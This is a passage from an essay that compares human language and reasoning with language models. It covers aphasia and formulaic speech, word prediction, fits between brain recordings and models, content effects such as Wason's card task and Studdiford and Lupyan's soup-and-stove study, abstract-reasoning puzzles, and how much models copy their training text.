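Jackson also suspected that automatic speech came from the right side of the brain. A century later the linguist Diana Van Lancker Sidtis arrived at a similar view, which she summarised in *Formulaic Language and Language Disorders* (2012). People with severe aphasia, usually from damage on the left, can often still count, swear and recite things they have memorised, and their speech contains an unusually high proportion of formulas. People with damage on the right, or in the structures beneath the cortex, use unusually few. People with Parkinson's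 disease, which disrupts these deeper structures, also use few formulas, while people with Alzheimer's disease, which leaves them intact, use many. Van Lancker Sidtis concludes that the left hemisphere composes new sentences, while a circuit in the right hemisphere and the deeper structures produces formulas.

A few brain injuries impair formulas but leave people able to form new sentences. In 1993 Lynn Speedie and colleagues described a man who had trouble reciting familiar blessings after a stroke deep in the right side of his brain, although he could still hold a conversation. If formulas survived in aphasia only because they are easier to say, no injury should have this effect. Such cases are better evidence than reaction times that people store some expressions separately from the means to build new ones. This evidence applies mainly to prayers, oaths, numbers and the like, and there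 is no reason to extend it to every string of words that a computer finds to be frequent. The division between the two sides of the brain can't be strict, since healthy people who count aloud in a scanner show activity on both.

Automatic speech is a poor guide to how much a person understands. *Adaptation of Melodic Intonation Therapy to Greek* describes a 64-year-old man whose own speech, more than two years after a stroke, consisted only of automatic sequences. He understood single words without difficulty but had more trouble as sentences grew more complex. The woman in the 1968 case had a much larger repertoire, including whole songs, but seemed to understand far less.

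### Reasoning without language

Louis Victor Leborgne, the most famous patient in the history of aphasia, could say only "tan". He had lost his speech 21 years before he came under the care of the surgeon Paul Broca in 1861. According to W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived*, he understood what the hospital staff said to him, pointed to objects they named and answered questions about numbers by holding up his fingers. Scientific American's *The man who couldn't speak and how he revolutionized psychology* adds that he could read a watch to the second and knew exactly how long he had been in the hospital.

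Leborgne shows that a person can understand without being able to talk, but he may still have thought in words. *Effect of Bilateral Opercular Syndrome on Speech Perception* reports on two people who had no voluntary control over their mouths and throats. Both were good at matching spoken words to pictures, and one could follow grammatically complicated sentences, so they had lost the movements of speech but kept much of their language. To find out whether people can reason without language, we need to study people who can no longer handle sentences in any form, even silently.

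In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia from damage to the left hemisphere. The men couldn't reliably tell a sentence like "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion". Yet they could do arithmetic in which order matters just as much. They treated 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 as different problems, and they could work out sums with brackets. Varley had earlier found that one man with severe aphasia could reason about causes and work out what somebody else would wrongly believe.

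These men had learned arithmetic with the help of language long before their strokes, and they still understood many single words. Their results show that an adult can reason without being able to build or follow sentences, but not that a child could learn to reason without that ability.

Brain scans of healthy people support the evidence from patients. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has mapped the areas at the front and side of the left hemisphere that respond when people read, listen or talk. These areas hardly respond when the same people do arithmetic or listen to music. Hope Kean and colleagues, including Fedorenko, extended this finding to formal logic in 2026 and concluded that people don't reason in a natural language such as English.

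People who echo without understanding may also have kept more of their intelligence than their speech suggests. López-Barroso and colleagues gave four people who had developed this kind of aphasia a test of choosing the piece that completes a visual pattern. All four got average scores. Three of them had recovered much of their language by then, but the fourth still had severe aphasia and echoed so much that some of the language tests were hard to give. This patient could work out how to complete a pattern but couldn't follow ordinary speech. We can't assume the same of the woman in the 1968 case, who had lost far more of her brain.

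In people, therefore, fluent recall is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. Some patients recite what they don't understand, and others understand a good deal but recite nothing. We normally take fluent speech as a sign of understanding because the two go together in nearly everyone we meet. This is sensible with healthy people, but it depends on how human brains usually work, so it gives us no reason to expect the same of a machine.

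### Shallow and deep understanding

If the brain's language areas don't do the reasoning, they may not do all of the understanding either. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose that the language system produces only a shallow representation of a sentence's meaning, and that people understand the sentence deeply when this representation reaches other parts of the brain. They call this transfer "exportation".

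Casto and colleagues give the example "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." The language system recognises the words and works out that the man does the transferring and the glue gets transferred. It also produces a rough meaning that doesn't depend on the exact wording, since brain responses are similar for paraphrases and even for translations. But they propose that it draws only on how people use words, and they write that by itself it doesn't understand things and "only knows how people talk about them". To imagine how the man did it, perhaps by scraping the glue off with a knife or by pressing the two pieces together, a person has to build a mental model of the scene, using what they know about glue and wood.

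People can evidently get by on shallow understanding for a while. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many readers until they try to say what it means. Casto and colleagues suggest that shallow understanding may be enough to exchange pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listen to a spouse complain about their day. They leave open whether people export most of what they hear or only a little of it.

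The brain's language areas respond as strongly to Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog", so they don't seem to check whether a sentence makes sense in the real world. The patients with aphasia who still know about the world and reason about it are further evidence for this. The argument from Chomsky's sentence is a little weaker than it looks, because equally strong responses can still differ in their detail.

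The best evidence for exportation concerns how people think about others' beliefs. A region towards the back of the right side of the brain responds when people think about what somebody believes. It responds when they read about a character's thoughts, even if nobody asks them about the story. It also responds when they watch silent films that require the same kind of thinking, so it is not a language area. It doesn't respond much to stories that pose a logically similar problem about a physical representation, such as a photograph that has gone out of date.

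The evidence for other brain systems is weaker. Areas that help people predict how objects will move respond more to word problems about physical events than to ones about social events. Olaf Hauk and colleagues reported in 2004 that reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" activates areas at or near those that move the tongue, hand or foot. Later researchers have found that such effects depend heavily on the task, and they disagree about whether understanding requires them. Swethasri Dravida and colleagues found in 2013 that people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the visual areas that respond to motion. Casto and colleagues cite this result as evidence against their own view and accept that strong evidence exists for very few systems.

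They also set out three criteria for good evidence. First, the brain region should have a specific function, because activity in a region with many functions could reflect any of them. Second, researchers should locate the region separately in each volunteer, since its position varies slightly between brains and averaging over many brains can mix its activity with that of neighbouring regions. Third, the region should respond above its resting level. In some older experiments, a region's activity only fell further below that level for one kind of story than for another, which is weak evidence that the region was helping.

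Evidence that people can understand a story deeply using only their language system would count against the proposal. But there is no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a story, so a defender can dismiss such a result by saying that the volunteers understood only shallowly. Activity outside the language system does not prove deep understanding either, since a scan would also show activity when a listener tried and failed to picture a confusingly described scene. At present the proposal is a well-motivated research programme with one strong example, and nobody has tested it decisively.

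The proposal makes the reply "people are parrots too" more precise. If the proposal is right, one part of the human brain handles language much as early language models did. Casto and colleagues compare that part to GPT-2. But the comparison covers only that part of the brain, and a person in whom only that part worked would probably resemble the woman in the 1968 case. The comparison also doesn't show that newer models understand only shallowly. There is evidence that models trained only on text develop partly separate components for language and reasoning, and Casto and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a machine needs added non-linguistic parts for deep understanding.

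### How far listeners predict

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and people predict words too. In 1999 Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed volunteers a picture of a boy with a cake and several inedible objects. When the volunteers heard "The boy will eat the cake", they tended to look at the cake before they heard the word "cake". When the verb was "move" instead of "eat", they looked later. They were predicting partly from what they could see and what they knew about food.

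Readers also slow down at words they don't expect. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found in 2013 that the delay grows roughly in proportion to the negative logarithm of the word's probability, the same quantity developers use as the penalty when they train a language model. With the probabilities in the earlier example, "pocket" should delay readers almost six times as much as "coffee" at the end of "She put milk and sugar in her..." (6.91 ÷ 1.20). But the delay doesn't prove that the reader had predicted another word, because an unexpected word might just be harder to fit into the sentence once the reader reaches it.

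Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by measuring how the brain responds just before an expected word. In 2005 Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas had people read sentences about a boy who goes out on a breezy day to fly something. Most people expect "a kite", so when they read "an" they can tell that their expectation was wrong before they reach the noun. The researchers reported that the brain responded to the unexpected "an". In 2018 Mante Nieuwland and colleagues reported that nine laboratories had repeated the experiment with 334 people and found a clear response to unexpected nouns but not to the unexpected "an". So readers may often predict roughly what is coming without predicting the exact word and its form.

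Understanding may not require much prediction either. In 2012 Ramesh Mishra and colleagues compared Indian university students with adults who had little schooling. When the students heard an adjective meaning "tall" or "high", they started looking at a picture of a door before they heard "door". The adults with little schooling waited for the noun but still understood the sentence, so prediction seems to be an aid to listening that reading practice strengthens, rather than a requirement for comprehension. Scott Alexander's argument from predictive coding requires that people learned their language by predicting, and even constant prediction by adults wouldn't show that.

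### Matching models to brains

Some researchers have gone further and compared the inside of a language model directly with brain activity. Volunteers read or listen to some text while a scanner or electrodes record their responses. The researchers feed the same text to a model and record the numbers that its internal units produce. They then look for a weighted sum of those numbers that comes as close as possible to the brain's response:

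predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is the activity of one unit in the model, and each *w* is a weight the researchers fit on most of the text. They use the rest to check how well the predicted responses correlate with the real ones.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict recordings of brain activity. The best models accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to explain in some of the recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy while they listened to a half-hour story. Activity before a word began carried information about that word, as one would expect if the listeners were predicting it. Both teams took their results as evidence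 that brains and language models share the principle of next-word prediction.

A model can explain "nearly all the variation that any model could explain" and still explain only a small part of the total variation in brain recordings. The recordings are noisy, so researchers divide a model's correlation by the highest correlation they think the noise allows. If that ceiling is 0.3, a model that reaches 0.3 gets a perfect score but accounts for only 9% of the variation (0.3² = 0.09).

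A good match also doesn't show that the model and the brain work the same way. A thermometer reading can predict an ice-cream seller's sales because both depend on the weather. The brain and the model respond to the same text, and anything in the text that affects both will produce a match. The method can weight thousands of units, so it is good at finding any such connection.

Carina Kauf and colleagues (2024) scrambled the word order of sentences before giving them to a model. The model's match with brain activity fell only slightly, so the match depended mostly on the words themselves rather than how they fitted together. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined a set of brain recordings that Schrimpf's team had used and found that much of the match came from sentence length, position in the passage and simple information about the meanings of individual words. Richard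 Antonello and Alexander Huth (2024) argued that models trained to predict words learn features useful for many language tasks, and that the brain could share those features without predicting anything.

In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues challenged the use of brain activity before a word begins as evidence of prediction. Neighbouring words are related, so a brain still responding to "sugar" can give a clue that "tea" may follow, even if it hasn't predicted "tea". The team looked for the same signals in systems that can't predict, including the sound of the recording itself, and found them there too. Goldstein's result is therefore not the direct evidence of prediction that it seemed to be, though the experiment with the cake is still good evidence that listeners predict.

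Better models have also become worse guides to people in some respects. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tracked models during training and found that their match with the brain's language areas rose while they were learning grammar, then levelled off, although they kept improving at tasks that need knowledge and reasoning. This fits the proposal that those areas handle only part of understanding. In 2026 Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argued that large models now predict words much better than people can, because they store far more facts and can use far more of the preceding text. As a result, they underestimate how much people slow down at difficult words.

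Comparisons with damaged brains need the same caution. The University of Tokyo's *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025) draws a parallel between chatbots that give convincing but incorrect answers and people with aphasia. People with damage to Wernicke's area, for example, often speak fluently but choose the wrong words and have trouble understanding others. Similar output, or even a similar overall pattern of activity, could again have different causes. The resemblance is also hard to check with the usual clinical tests. According to *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which adapts one of those tests for language models, the tests are based on the assumption that speakers are under pressures that a model may not have. For example, people who struggle to produce each word have a reason to leave out the small ones, which doesn't apply to a model.

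Interfering with a system is a better way to learn about its mechanism than correlating its activity with something else. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for language units in models with the method Fedorenko uses to find language areas in people, which compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. Switching off a small number of these units made the models much worse at language, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. This shows that the models' language ability depends on these units, which no correlation with a brain scan could show. It doesn't establish that the units work the way brain cells do.

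## Whether everyday reasoning is pattern matching

Critics who say that language models only match patterns usually assume that people do something better. One version is that people reason with world models, internal representations of how some part of the world works, which they use to figure out what would happen. Someone with a good world model of kitchens who is right about soup should also be right about stew. But psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often solve a problem about one subject and fail a problem with the same logical form about another, which is called a content effect.

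### Wason's cards

The best-known example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

Most people choose A and 4, or only A. Only about one person in ten gives the right answer, which is A and 7. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 4 could.

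Now suppose you are a police officer in a bar, enforcing the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. One customer is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 22 and one is 16. You need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave both puzzles to 40 students in Florida. Twenty-nine solved the beer puzzle, and none solved the one about letters and numbers.

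A North Coast Journal columnist who tried a similar pair of puzzles reports the neuroscientist David Eagleman's explanation that the brain has evolved special programs for dealing with entitlement and obligation. A simpler explanation is that the officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas the person with the cards has to find out whether the rule is true. The story also matters, since Paul Pollard and Jonathan Evans found in 1987 that people did much worse on the drinking puzzle when it left out the police officer.

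In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested a version of the task without the bar or the beer, using a rule that people must satisfy "precondition P" before taking "action A". About 61% chose the right cards, compared with 19% for a version with arbitrary symbols. Because the rule described no familiar situation, these people were probably using a general pattern for permissions. That pattern is quite abstract, so evidence of pattern matching isn't necessarily evidence against abstraction.

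### Even numbers that look odd

People who fail Wason's task may not know the logic. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, therefore tested rules that nearly everybody knows, such as that only the last digit makes a number even or odd. His participants understood this rule, but some still classified 798 as odd (Barncard, 2013), presumably because of the 7 and the 9.

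Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that people made such mistakes even without time pressure and when they could state the rule in full. They also said that some scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, were not triangles. A sizeable minority thought that 400 was more even than 798.

This is a content effect in about the simplest task possible, and ignorance can't explain it. According to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the 'Trianglest'*, Lupyan attributes it to a failure to abstract fully from the details of the input. But most answers were right, and some people follow rules very well. In Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013), Lupyan said the real question is how people ever overcome these limitations.

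### The soup and the stove

Thirteen years later, in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Zach Studdiford and Lupyan compared people with language models on everyday cause and effect. They gave 142 people short stories with a blank and asked which of two words or phrases was more likely to fill it. Each person did 55 of the 433 problems, which were of 11 types. Guessing would give 50% correct.

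| Problem | Right answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | colder | 31% |
| The soup is on the … Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |
| Ali is behind the wagon and pushes on it. The wagon … | moves | 100% |
| Ali is in the wagon and pushes on it. The wagon … | doesn't move | 25% |
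| Milwaukee is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Milwaukee is … Ali. | North of | 50% |

On average, people got 71% right. In a second set of problems, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only a noun. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. People were also twice as likely to think that an empty teapot would wet the table when knocked over as they were to think this of an empty jar.

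People had particular trouble with compass directions. Turning around doesn't change whether something is north of you, but people often answered as if it did. They got 64% right on compass problems about cities and other distant places, and 58% on ones about nearby things such as paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind an outdoor scene where north is fixed, while "painting" brings to mind a room, where people think in terms of front and behind. That would be a good explanation if people found "in front of" and "behind" easier with nearby things. Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that people did, but the averages they report are 67% for nearby things and 75% for distant ones.

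Only about 18 people answered each of the original problems (142 × 55 ÷ 433), so small differences between single problems don't mean much. For example, 65% answered correctly when a box was north of Ali, which is more than for the problem about Milwaukee. But the difference between 95% and 31% for the soup is far too large to be chance.

Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same problems to 46 language models. Google's Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, came closest to the human pattern. Its average scores correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was based on 22 averages, two for each type of problem, one with the outcome missing and one with the cause missing. The match on individual problems of the same type was only moderate, but it held across many models, and how common the word sequences were didn't explain it.

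The researchers also tested whether people were being careless. They gave the problems to a second group of 70 people (49 according to the paper's methods section), and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Getting a question wrong once multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, which would raise a 30% chance of a mistake to 62%. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. So carelessness and guessing can't explain most of the mistakes.

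### Switching off parts of a model

To find out why the models made humanlike mistakes, Studdiford and Lupyan examined their attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another. (The paper sometimes calls them neurons.) They changed a word in a problem, recorded a head's activity on the changed version, and put that activity into the model while it worked on the original. Then they calculated

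effect of the head = preference before the swap − preference after the swap

where the preference is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one.

Suppose a model scores "North of" 4 points above the alternative in a problem about a painting. If replacing one head's activity with its activity from the same problem about a vase reduces this lead to 1, the effect is 3, although the object shouldn't affect the answer. If using its activity from a version where the painting is *south* of Ali reduces the lead only to 3.5, the effect is 0.5, although the direction should affect the answer. This head is content-sensitive, while one with the opposite results is abstraction-sensitive. Studdiford and Lupyan classified heads using 2,730 such changes and found both kinds in the models they examined.

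They then switched off more and more heads of one kind, up to half the heads in the model, and checked how well the model's answers still matched people's. The table shows how much lower the correlation was when they switched off content-sensitive heads rather than others.

| Models and problems | Compared with removing abstraction-sensitive heads | Compared with removing random heads |
|---|---|---|
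| Gemma 4 12B, original problems | 0.20 lower | 0.21 lower |
| 15 models, original problems | 0.14 lower | 0.12 lower |
| Gemma 4 12B, problems that differ only in a noun | 0.45 lower | 0.61 lower |

These figures come from curves fitted across all the numbers of heads removed, so they don't give the effect of removing any particular number. But the direction is consistent, and removing abstraction-sensitive heads from Gemma even did less harm to the match than removing heads at random. The activity of content-sensitive heads was also a better predictor of which problems people would find hard, though the advantage was small after controlling for problem type and simple word statistics.

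One weakness is that content-sensitive heads tend to be in a model's earlier layers, so removing them disturbs everything the model computes afterwards. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

### From models to people

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning "in people and LLMs makes heavy use of pattern-matching". Their evidence is fairly good for the smaller models. The conclusion about people is less secure because the researchers did not disable any part of a person's brain, and the conclusion assumes that similar mistakes have similar causes. Language models learned from text that people wrote, in which a lit stove usually means that something is about to get hot, so they could have picked up people's expectations without reasoning the way people do.

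The test was also biased towards content. An accurate world model would solve every problem, so the parts of a system that run it can't explain why some problems cause more mistakes than others. Whatever produces a humanlike pattern of mistakes must respond to something else. This is almost guaranteed for problems that differ only in a noun, because a model that can no longer tell stew from coffee can't reproduce the difference in how people perform on the two. So the results are compatible with people using world models for most of the 71% they get right.

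The more accurate models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their answers predicted human answers less well because they avoided mistakes that people made. Gemma 4 12B matched people most closely and got only 61% right. The more accurate models may rely more on abstract representations, but Studdiford and Lupyan think it more likely that later training taught them to form abstractions suited to the task. They couldn't examine the models' internals to check. Despite answering less like people, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning before answering the problems that people found hard. Some problems may be hard for almost any reasoner, which would explain part of the resemblance between people and models.

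Some of the "mistakes" may not be mistakes. People had to choose the most likely words to fill a gap in a story. If the storyteller mentions that Ali turned on the stove, it is reasonable to guess that Ali is about to heat the soup. Somebody who answers "warmer" may know that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table. This would also explain why the noun matters, because people reheat stew on a stove more often than coffee. It explains the compass problems less well, although a reader might still assume that the storyteller mentioned Ali turning around because it changes something.

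Finally, people may have an ability they don't always manage to use. In the 1960s Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they actually say when they are tired, distracted or short of memory. Psychologists now apply the distinction to other abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (and not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrot paper), gives an example in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it.

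Studdiford and Lupyan reply that performance lapses would be sporadic, whereas people repeated their mistakes. But a lasting limitation also causes consistent failures. Piaget's babies repeatedly failed to search, and nobody would expect them to do better a few minutes later. The 95% who filled in "table" also show that people have the relevant knowledge of soup and stoves. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causes and can step back and notice a mistake. Their experiment is good evidence of what people do by default, but much weaker evidence of what they can do.

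### Time, paper and training

Several theories can explain both the mistakes and people's ability to correct them. Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder argue that people reason sensibly within limits of time, memory and computation. In this view, a person may have a good world model but take a shortcut when running it seems like too much effort.

Another theory distinguishes two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), but Jonathan Evans had developed a version much earlier from his work on arguments like these:

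- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. Therefore, some millionaires are not rich people.

Both arguments have the same form, and neither conclusion follows. In 1983, Evans and his colleagues found that about 70% of people accepted arguments like the first, which have believable conclusions, but only about 10% accepted arguments like the second, which have unbelievable ones. Evans thinks that fast thinking judges a conclusion by whether it is believable, and that people need deliberate thinking to judge the logic.

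In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that the mind makes up each thought on the spot by adapting traces of earlier thoughts, and has no store of beliefs and principles to consult. It works like a judge without a written code, who decides a case by comparing it with earlier ones. This is pattern recall by analogy, and Chater considers it the basis of human intelligence, including its imaginative leaps. He rejects both hidden world models and a division of the mind into two systems.

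Chater draws on experiments such as one that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Chater takes this to show that people invent reasons when asked. The people who wrote justifications for their wrong answers in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment may also have been inventing reasons. The 2005 experiment is weaker evidence that people have no stable principles at all, since few people have firm views about which of two strangers is better looking.

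Studdiford and Lupyan think brains and artificial neural networks normally solve problems by pattern matching. They consider this a good method because the details usually matter in ordinary life. Their view is close to Chater's, but they allow for abstract world models.

These accounts suggest different predictions about what would help:

| Account | More time | Pen and paper | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
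| World models used under limits | Fewer mistakes on any subject | Fewer mistakes, because there is less to keep in mind | Makes a model easier to use |
| Fast and deliberate thinking | Fewer mistakes, if something prompts people to deliberate | Helps people who are already deliberating | Teaches rules for deliberate thinking, which may become automatic |
| Improvising from precedents | Helps if a better precedent comes to mind | Lets people build long arguments out of short steps | Helps with problems like the ones they practised |
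| Pattern matching | Little help by itself | Helps mainly with formal problems, such as sums and logic | Helps mainly with formal problems |

The evidence is mixed on whether people reason better with more time. In 2005 Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found that people given only ten seconds for each argument relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. This fits both the theory of two kinds of thinking and the theory of world models under limits. But Lupyan's participants misjudged 798 even with no time limit. And in 2017 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that most people who reasoned correctly had already given the right answer when they had to respond at once, so deliberation often isn't what produces it.

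Training in logic does little to improve performance on Wason's task. In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues reported that students who took a one-semester logic course improved by only about 3%. A short lesson on how obligations work helped more, as one would expect if people reason with patterns of intermediate generality. Formal training does carry over to some everyday problems, though Studdiford and Lupyan say they know of no evidence that it carries over to problems like theirs. Also in 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and the people then applied this to everyday questions on subjects the lesson hadn't covered. This result is hard to explain if people can only match new cases to similar old ones.

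Working on paper clearly helps people with long sums. All four accounts can explain this, so we need to know whether it also removes content effects. Studdiford and Lupyan let people work at their own pace but gave them no paper or training. A useful follow-up would have the same people draw Ali, the painting and a compass, then answer the question again. If they got nearly everything right whichever noun was used, that would be evidence that they had a world model but hadn't bothered to use it.

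### Melanie Mitchell's case for a difference

Mitchell thinks people and language models reason differently. She accepts that people predict words, but told WBUR's *Brainwaves* in February 2026 that "a lot more" than that goes on in human brains. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she warned of performance without competence, as when a student memorises the solution to a textbook problem but can't solve a slightly different one.

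She and Martha Lewis gave people and OpenAI's GPT models analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, for example, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. They then made up new alphabets by moving some letters or replacing letters with symbols. If *k* comes after *s* in the new alphabet, the answer is *pqrk*. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse. The models seem to have depended on the familiar alphabet, but they were GPT-3 and its early successors. Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu have replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code solved such problems. If they are right, the models failed because of limits on their performance, as Piaget's babies may have done.

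Mitchell's other main experiment concerns how people and models reach their right answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from her group, used 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and state it in words. People saw pictures, while the models received tables of numbers, each standing for a colour.

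OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 76% of the puzzles, and people did for 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for reasons the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. The same was true of about 27% of right answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% from people. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This worked for the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

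A stated rule needn't be the one a model used, but over 90% of the grids that the researchers checked were consistent with the stated rule. The human figures are less reliable because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than the reported one. Nobody has tested whether people would also find strange numerical rules if they saw numbers. The models that Beger and colleagues tested date from 2025.

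The models did much worse when they saw pictures. With programming tools, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It evidently worked out some rules that it couldn't apply, partly because the models had trouble telling the size of a grid from an image. A test that counted only right answers would have overrated o3 on the tables of numbers and underrated it on the pictures.

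These findings are compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's. Studdiford and Lupyan found the closest match to people in a small model answering quick questions about kitchens and compasses, while Mitchell's group tested larger models on puzzles that require working out a new rule. The irrelevant details that mislead people and models can also differ. A person who expects the stew to get warmer relies on what usually happens when somebody turns on a stove. Gemini's rule about colour codes is a precise procedure that applies to any grid. It doesn't come from everyday experience, and a person looking at the picture would have no reason to think of it.

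## What language models copy and what they compute

Critics who call language models parrots claim that the models copy their training text, and anyone who has that text can check. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training text, so researchers have measured copying mostly in small open models, which are much weaker than the ones people use today.

### Counting copied strings

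The usual method is to take every run of *n* words (an n-gram) in an output and look for it in the training text. The share of n-grams that don't occur there is the output's n-gram novelty. Suppose a model's entire training text is "The ferry leaves at noon on Sundays. The bus to the harbour leaves at six." The model then writes, "The ferry to the harbour leaves at noon."

| n | Runs in the output | Runs missing from the training text | Novelty |
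|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 ("ferry to") | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Novelty tends to rise with *n* in any text, because long strings rarely recur. A model's novelty figure therefore means little without the same figure for new text written by people.

In 2023 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2 and three smaller models, using a set of tests called RAVEN. They compared the models' text with human writing that was similar to the training data but not included in it. The models' text was much less novel than the human writing in small structures, such as pairs of grammatically linked words. It was as novel or more so in larger structures, such as the overall shape of a sentence. But GPT-2 sometimes copied long passages, some of more than 1,000 words.

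A year later William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar tested the Pythia family of open models and found nearly the reverse. The models' strings of more than four words were less novel than people's, while their shorter strings were more novel. The two teams used different models, training texts and human baselines, so both results may be right. Merrill's team also found that larger models copied more, and that copying depended partly on how the program picks each token, which its operator can change. A program that keeps to the most probable tokens copies more than one that draws freely from the whole list.

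Text can also repeat grammatical patterns without repeating words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they called templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit the same template. When models summarised film reviews, about 95% of their summaries contained at least one template six words long, compared with 38% of the human texts.

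That gap is partly a matter of length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The number of templates per 100 words gives a more mixed picture:

| Type of text | Human summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.0 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Medical research reviews | 4.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| News | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

People who summarise medical research follow a strict format, and by this measure they were more repetitive than either model.

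Shaib and colleagues also searched for the templates of one model, OLMo, in its training text and found about three quarters of them among the most common sequences there. Their abstract compares this with 35% for human writing. But the body of the paper gives nearly the same figure, 34%, for randomly chosen sequences that were not templates, so the 35% doesn't seem to be a human baseline. The result does show that OLMo learned the sentence patterns it often repeats from its training text rather than in the later training that turned it into a chatbot.

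### New wording and new ideas

The sentence about the ferry is completely novel at *n* = 6, although the model could have made it by splicing two training sentences. The training text doesn't contain the claim that the ferry goes to the harbour, so the sentence may be false. A model that wrote "On Sundays the boat departs at midday" would be paraphrasing its training text, but five of the sentence's six word pairs would count as new.

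Real models also copy sentences while changing the words. OLMo's training text contained a review with the sentence "This is shy, redundant and may veer into the quartiers of irritation." When Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the words leading up to it, the model wrote, "This is timid, recursive, and could veer into the quarters of annoyance." The longest string the two sentences share is "veer into the", but the second is plainly a copy of the first with near-synonyms substituted. The researchers also prompted OLMo with passages that its training text repeated many times. It reproduced 5.3% of them word for word and matched the sequence of parts of speech in 6.4%, including the exact copies, so a search for exact matches missed about a sixth of the copying.

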